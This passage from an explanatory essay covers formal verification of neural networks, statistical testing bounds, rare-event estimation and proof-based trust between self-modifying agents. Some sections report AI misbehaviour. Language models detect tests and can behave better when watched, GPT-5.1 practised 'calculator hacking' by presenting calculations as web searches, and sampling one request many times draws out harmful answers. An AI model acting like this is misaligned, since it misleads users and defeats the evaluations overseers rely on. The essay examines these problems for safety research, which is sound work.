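| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing, never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | Proved for the one network tried | 5.4 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
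| If it is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, disproved for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Disproved for the one network tried | 11 hours |

The last result confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the row above it turned out to be acceptable, because the property was stricter than the engineers needed. They occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

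The size of the region also affects the running time. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five (rescaled) measurements would alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

These proofs cover only the advice. Proving that aircraft following it will never collide would also require a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex did not strictly guarantee soundness, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed.

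### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem is *NP-complete*. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

1. Give the network one input for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.
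2. For each clause, add a neuron. For "*a* or *b* or not *c*", compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))). This is 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 in every other case.
3. Add up the results. With *n* clauses, the total is *n* exactly when the inputs satisfy all of them.
4. Rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as ½. For each input *x*, compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1, and require it to be 0.

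Anyone who can tell whether the network ever gives these outputs can therefore tell whether the clauses have a solution. The original proof used a different expression in step 4, which wrongly allows the value ½. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer every question of this kind in polynomial time. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, this limits general methods and doesn't rule out a quick proof for a particular network. An input that causes a violation is always a short proof of it, since anyone can run the network on that input, but a proof that no violation exists may have to be very long.

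### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which tested 13 tools on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The ACAS Xu questions, some of which originally took days, now have a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN won, using sloping-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that it also won the year before, when it proved 1,493 properties in the main track and disproved 1,082.

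The networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter, with its stability test | 275 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu (each network) | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Classifiers for small pictures of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet-16, a picture classifier from 2014 | 138 million |

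Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition. Even this comparison makes the verifiers look more capable than they are, because some of the 18 questions about VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network with it in mind, but the network then makes more mistakes. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' paper uses six such networks, four of which sort small pictures into ten classes. One of the four classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. For another 6.6 per cent, it reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

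A wider version of the network classified more pictures correctly, 85.4 per cent, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60.3 per cent and ran out of time on 14.3 per cent. If the wider network is robust on all the unresolved pictures, its true figure is 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2025 competition, the second-placed tool gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they look for errors by checking whether tools contradict each other, which misses any error that all the tools share. One benchmark therefore deliberately includes violations that are hard to find. A tool that reports a proof for one of those questions must have a bug. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs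 that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently.

They hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check, so that nobody would need to trust the tool's code. That would matter more as AI systems write more of the tools. Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, is one example. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

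### Transformers

Modern language models are *transformers*, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks of the same size. Their main component, *attention*, takes a weighted average of information from different parts of the input, using weights that also depend on the input. Interval bounds on this average are loose. Suppose attention averages two values that are both 10, using weights that add up to 1 but may each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The average is always 10, but an interval calculation that treats the weights as independent gives a range from 8 to 12, and later layers magnify the error.

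The competition's vision transformers show how much researchers have to simplify networks to verify them. The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed them, cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to analyse. The models classify only about 60 per cent of small pictures correctly. In the questions, each colour value can change by at most one step out of 255, and a verifier has 100 seconds for each picture.

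In 2024, Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange proved that it is undecidable whether a given transformer that reads text accepts any input at all, for an idealised class of transformers with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length. Real computers use numbers with a fixed number of digits, which makes the question decidable, but the researchers showed that it can then be *NEXPTIME-hard*, meaning that no polynomial-time method can solve it, whether or not P = NP. These are worst-case results too, so a useful proof about a particular transformer remains possible.

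### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

The 50-layer example had a short proof because we knew that its two neurons together computed |*x*|. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find this kind of structure in trained networks by working out from the parameters what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether knowing this kind of structure shortens proofs.

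They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, such as four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists of four, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on every one. This proof is long and requires no understanding of the model. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, most of them shorter, and compared how much computation each needed and how high an accuracy it could guarantee.

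The models had learned to give larger numbers more weight in attention and then copy the number with the most weight. A proof that uses this fact can cover many lists at once. If the first number is 50 and the other three are smaller, there are 125,000 ways to choose those three. If the model still outputs 50 for the choice that brings it closest to a wrong output, it outputs 50 for all of them. Finding that choice without trying them all requires knowing how attention weighs the numbers.

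Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. They called the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". The parameters mostly follow the learned method, but with small, irregular deviations. In practice these mostly cancel out, but unless each one is checked, the proof must cover the case where they all push in the same harmful direction. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. The worst-case error also compounds from one step of the calculation to the next, much as the interval bounds grew from layer to layer.

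Later work extended the method to other small tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations by other researchers gave no useful guarantee. Writing a proof is therefore also a strict test of whether an explanation is complete.

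A threefold saving on 14,400 inputs is modest, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model. Its guarantees are also weaker in one respect than those for ACAS Xu, because a proof of 95 per cent accuracy over all inputs allows errors on the other 5 per cent and may not identify them.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, is trying to develop *heuristic arguments* to deal with the structureless errors. These arguments treat unexplained errors as independent unless there is evidence that they are connected. They would give better estimates but not guarantees, because they rest on that assumption.

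### Properties that nobody can write down yet

More computing power and better explanations would help with the size of networks. They wouldn't help with a property that has no exact definition. "No small change flips this label" has one:

If |*x*′ᵢ − *xᵢ*| ≤ *δ* for every *i*, then *f* gives *x*′ the same label as *x*.

"Gives no harmful advice" has no such definition, because nobody can specify the set *Y* of harmless answers. Even a network with 275 parameters would be impossible to verify against it. The reverse also happens. "Never outputs this particular sentence, whatever the prompt" is an exact property, but for a trillion-parameter model nobody knows how to prove it from the parameters. (A filter that blocks the sentence can enforce it easily.)

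*Science of Safe AI* reports that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. It also points out that the small changes researchers study differ from those that occur in practice, such as rain or fog in front of a camera. One competition benchmark does use a physical change, moving a camera in a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

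Researchers sometimes use a second network to describe more realistic changes to the input. In one benchmark, a generator network produces pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can try to prove that the estimate is nearly right throughout a range of distances and surroundings. But if the generator draws fog badly, we learn little from the proof about how well the estimates hold up in real fog.

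The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to the problem of harmful advice. Marco Casadio and colleagues built one of them from a collection of medical questions to chatbots, because a chatbot that recognises such questions can handle them more carefully. They defined each region in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
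3. Use an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all these lists.

The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. This is an exact question about a network with only about 4,000 parameters, and verifiers have 20 seconds to answer it. But a patient might rephrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or the advice the chatbot gives once it has recognised the question.

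*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 AI researchers and officials helped to prepare, distinguishes *verification*, checking whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A verifier can prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. Checking whether the box contains what patients actually write is validation, and it can't be done by calculating with the network's parameters.

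## What testing and trends can guarantee

Nobody can yet prove from a chatbot's parameters that it never gives harmful advice, but its developers can ask it a thousand questions and have doctors read the answers. If all thousand answers are harmless, the developers can calculate a likely upper limit on how often its later answers will be harmful, provided that the later questions resemble the ones in the test.

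### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For example, if a system gives 1,000 answers and none is harmful, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 3 in 1,000.

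The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

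Testing can't rule out failure completely, as a proof over all inputs can. It can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and making that bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years, and strictly speaking the engineers would have to start again each time they changed the software.

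Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that backup programs don't solve the problem. Suppose two teams write separate programs that each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and an accident happens only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens in one hour out of 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing whether two programs almost never fail together takes as long as testing one program to the same standard.

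Language models can be tested much faster than aircraft, but they also have far more chances to fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query them billions of times a day. If a million test queries produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in a million. At a billion queries a day, that bound still allows 3,000 harmful answers daily, which may be acceptable if the harm is a bad recipe but not if it is catastrophic.

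### Yudkowsky's barrel

In the 2013 discussion that MIRI published, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, said Yudkowsky didn't seem to trust statistical guarantees of any sort. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them "to do what the guarantee actually says" but doubted that they guaranteed anything more. If a barrel's contents really were independent and identically distributed, and 1,000 draws had produced no failures, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

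His figure is lower than the rule of three's because he was estimating the chance that the next draw fails, while the rule of three gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record. The chance that the next draw fails is an average over all the rates that might be true. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, that chance after *n* successes is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.

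Test results can guarantee a failure rate only if later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Yudkowsky objected that a system run 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is no longer drawing from the same distribution. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of emergencies and never at any other time. If one test case in 10,000 is an emergency, the system fails in one test case in a million. If one case in ten is an emergency after release, it fails in one case in 1,000, even though the system hasn't changed.

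Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. He thought testing would be less useful for a superintelligence, because its circumstances would change so much. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover works in an extremely restricted environment, and its engineers can assume that disturbances will stay below a certain size.

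### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, makes the assumption explicit and needs very little else. Suppose an airline uses a neural network to predict how late each flight will be.

1. Take 99 past flights that the network wasn't trained on, and note how far each prediction was from the actual delay.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. Suppose the 90th is 12 minutes.
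3. For the next flight, report the network's prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

This range contains the true delay with a probability of at least 90 per cent if the 100 flights are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new flight's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the margin is the *k*-th smallest past error, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.

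The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so a bad network still gets a valid range, only a wider one. But the 90 per cent is an average over all flights. If one flight in ten is in a snowstorm, the range could be wrong for all of those flights and right for all the rest. And if the airline starts flying to new airports, the new flights aren't exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer applies.

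*Science of Safe AI* warns that in medicine, each new patient may be unlike the data a system learned from. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly tried conformal prediction and similar methods for language models on single questions. But an AI agent takes a series of steps, and each depends on what happened in earlier ones, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable, though whole tasks might be.

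### New uses and persistent users

The more capable a system is, the harder it is to test it on the cases it will later meet. People give a better system new jobs, and its record on the old jobs is weaker evidence of how it will do on the new ones. Some users also deliberately look for failures, so their requests are far from a random sample.

Asking a model the same question many times can be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' training. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with some randomness. An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not.

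| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, the judge's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from the judge's errors.

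Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even without trying to defeat the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who has tested one wording thoroughly may therefore know little about how the model will respond to another.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a million trials. The rule of three would then bound its failure rate in tests, but not in use.

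Language models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given a random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

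Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it need not. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

A possible remedy is to make tests look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking users' conversations with an earlier model, removing the earlier model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost 100 per cent of traditional evaluations, most of which used invented examples. OpenAI also searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or overseen, and found similar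 rates in real and simulated conversations. This second measure works only if the models' reasoning appears in what they write.

Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and running those tools again could change real files or websites. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions fooled a judge only 11.6 per cent of the time. Giving the simulating model more information, such as the original session and a copy of the code, raised the rate to 49.5 per cent, about what it would be if the judge were guessing.

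Simulation makes test cases more like later ones, but not identical to them. The conversations come from people who were talking to the old model, and those people may ask more of a better one. OpenAI also says its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Estimating what the test is too small to show

A test that finds no failures can't distinguish a failure rate slightly below the lowest it can detect from one a billion times lower. Several groups have tried to get more information from the same number of trials.

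The same query can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test, then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability roughly follows a power law.

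For example, suppose the riskiest query in a typical 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. At 1.8, the riskiest query would get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. The developers can forecast this before they have seen any harmful answers.

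Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all their test sizes. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, which makes a model look safer than it is. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In that experiment, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

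Their test queries and later queries came from the same computer-generated pool, so the distribution of queries never changed. They also never checked a forecast against the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

Another approach, *importance sampling*, is to draw samples from an altered source that produces the rare failure more often, then correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from an altered model as from the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

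Importance sampling fails if the altered source never produces the event either. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that doesn't need to find a single example of the event. They tried to estimate how often tiny language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next word whose true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true values, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

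One method records the model's internal activity on random inputs and splits each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce a given word. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the word.

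Wu and Hilton think the internal approach is still worth pursuing because some inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output. But if we treat the outputs as random, we can still estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing that output.

In later work on the same models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest words, while the method of recombining parts tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from word to word. Which method is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, the method that tends to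 overestimate is the best choice.

Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models whose internals can't be seen. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of over 1,000 words, one in ten of those prompts produces over 3,000, and one in five of those produces over 10,000. The probability of an answer over 10,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. At each stage the program makes variations on the prompts that reached it, so it doesn't have to find a rare prompt by chance.

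Eshra and colleagues used this to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 trials. But their prompts are artificial strings of text fragments, and the probabilities changed substantially when they generated the strings differently. They present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

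Researchers check all these estimates against brute-force counts, which are practical only when the event isn't too rare or the model is small. For a one-in-a-trillion failure of a large model, they would have to trust that the method still works without being able to check it.

### Smooth averages and particular surprises

Developers also rely on trends from one model to the next. A language model's *training loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word, averaged over a huge amount of text. This loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power and data. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Indices that combine many capability tests have also risen fairly steadily.

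An average can be regular even when its parts are not, as with the long-run frequencies of a chaotic system. Suppose a skill affects one word in 100,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those words from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on the loss curve.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in the 2022 paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent.

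Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how people score the tests. If a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability *q*, the whole answer is right with probability *q*⁴. If the model improves steadily on single digits, from 32 to 53 to 95 per cent, its score on whole sums jumps from about 1 to 8 to 81 per cent.

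This explains some surprises well, but it helps forecasters only if they know in advance which skill to measure and how finely to measure it. Some trends also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, until GPT-4 got almost every question right.

Newer models have surprised their makers with unwanted habits as well as abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a habit OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI concluded after the release that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed the habit beforehand.

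Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well simulating deployment predicts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three GPT-5 models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

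The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model would have done about as well overall. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5.

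## Guarantees for systems that rewrite themselves

A test result applies to one version of a system, so developers have to repeat the tests for each new release. Some systems now write the next version themselves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes AI agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that perform better. Any edit might invalidate a proof about the old code, so people who rely on a constraint need to know whether it will still hold after future edits.

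A guarantee can sometimes survive when a system rewrites itself. Suppose the chooser may also rewrite the counter's list of moves, which starts as "add 2" and "subtract 4". A guard admits a proposed move only if the number to add or subtract is even. The invariant is now that the counter's value is even and so is every move on the list. Playing a move keeps the value even, and the guard keeps odd moves off the list, so the counter will never show 7, however many times the chooser rewrites the list.

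This proof assumes that the guard never changes. But a system that can improve every part of itself may eventually propose a better guard, perhaps one that can evaluate moves too complicated for the old one. The old guard then has to decide whether to accept its replacement.

### Approving actions without listing them

By Vinge's law, an agent can't list in advance what a more capable successor will do, so it has to approve the successor on more general grounds. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) use the title phrase for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Arbital compares the agent's position to that of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't foresee its moves but were justified in believing it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. An agent deciding whether to think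 for another minute is in much the same position, because it doesn't yet know what it will conclude.

An agent that could foresee its successor's actions could check them one by one. Otherwise it has to prove a single statement about all of them:

For every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe.

"For every" is a *quantifier*. Arbital's rule is that an agent should refer to its successor's specific actions only inside quantifiers. The original evenness proof follows this rule because it doesn't specify which move the chooser will make.

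In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. They called these *tiling agents* because each generation approves the next, which creates a repeating pattern. The agents' goals are part of the pattern, so if it could continue indefinitely, every generation would have the same goals as the first.

### The Löbian obstacle

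The simplest design for a tiling agent doesn't work. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system *T* that includes ordinary arithmetic, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T* but finds proofs faster.

1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in *T* that every action the successor takes is safe.
2. It can prove that the successor acts only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
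3. To get from step 2 to step 1, it needs another premise: for every action *b*, if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*" only if *T* can prove *X* itself.
5. So *T* could prove the premise in step 3 only if it could prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If *T* proves only true statements and some actions are dangerous, it can't.

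The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. People reasoning outside *T* may have good reason to believe that everything *T* proves is true, but the agent can't prove this in *T*.

The short proof of Löb's theorem assumes that *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*". Logicians can use a standard technique to write a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*".

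1. If *T* proves *L*, then it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*". It can also check its own proof of *L*, so it proves "*T* proves *L*". Together these give a proof of *X*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *X*".
3. Combining this with the supposition, *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*".
4. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore also proves "*T* proves *L*".
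5. Steps 3 and 4 together give a proof of *X* in *T*.

The obstacle affects even very simple constraints. Suppose the counter's new guard would admit any move that *T* proves to be even. Before approving it, the old guard has to prove that it will never admit "add 3", which means proving that *T* contains no proof that 3 is even. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving this in *T* would also prove that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The old guard could approve a new guard that just checked whether a number's last digit was even, because that test doesn't rely on proofs that nobody has seen yet, and *T* can prove that it is correct.

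Limiting the agent's resources doesn't automatically help either, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

### Partial solutions and their costs

One solution is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. If an agent's system consists of *T* and an extra axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, the agent can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. That successor can't approve another one like itself. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever *T* and the earlier axioms prove is true, can begin a line of ten successors. The last can't approve any successor that relies on proofs in the same way.

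*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive ways of letting an endless series of generations each trust the next can let an agent put off an important task forever. This is called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so today's version leaves it. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

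"The button eventually gets pressed" is a liveness property, and proving one requires a quantity that can't decrease forever. The number of days left before a deadline is such a quantity. The version running on the last day can't defer to a later one, so it has to press the button. But somebody has to choose a deadline in advance for every such task.

Another approach is to change what the agent has to prove. Although the old guard can't prove in *T* that its replacement will admit only even moves, it can prove that the replacement will admit only moves that come with a valid proof of evenness in *T*, because checking a proof is mechanical. If the replacement must also demand this of any guard it approves, the requirement applies to every later guard, and anyone who trusts *T* can conclude that the counter stays even. The drawback is that the designers have to build in this rule. An agent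 that approved successors only on proof that their actions would be safe couldn't adopt it, because it still couldn't infer "safe" from "provably safe".

Some agents can tile, meaning they can approve successors similar to themselves, if their environment is simple enough. Earlier work proved that certain agents can do this in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, are such environments. An agent that deals with people and markets could rarely prove these facts about them.

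The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this point to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong didn't show that such agents do tile, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected value. This approach gives up certainty. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a fault. The chance that 1,000 rewrites introduce none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

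### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a design that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a rewrite only after an internal program has proved that the change raises its expected utility, the average score it can expect on a scale its designers chose. If the machine's axioms are true, every rewrite raises its expected utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls the Gödel machine the canonical example of self-improvement by proof.

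But the Löbian obstacle returns when a rewrite would change the program that searches for proofs. To show that a new searcher is at least as good as the old one, the machine has to show that the rewrites the new searcher approves will be real improvements, which requires showing that the theorems the new searcher proves are true. A Gödel machine that plays chess could replace its chess routine based on a proof about chess, but it would have much more trouble improving its proof searcher, which decides on all later improvements.

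Moser and colleagues point out that requiring proof that each rewrite is an improvement also means rejecting infinitely many real improvements. Proving that one program is better than another can require proving that the worse one runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

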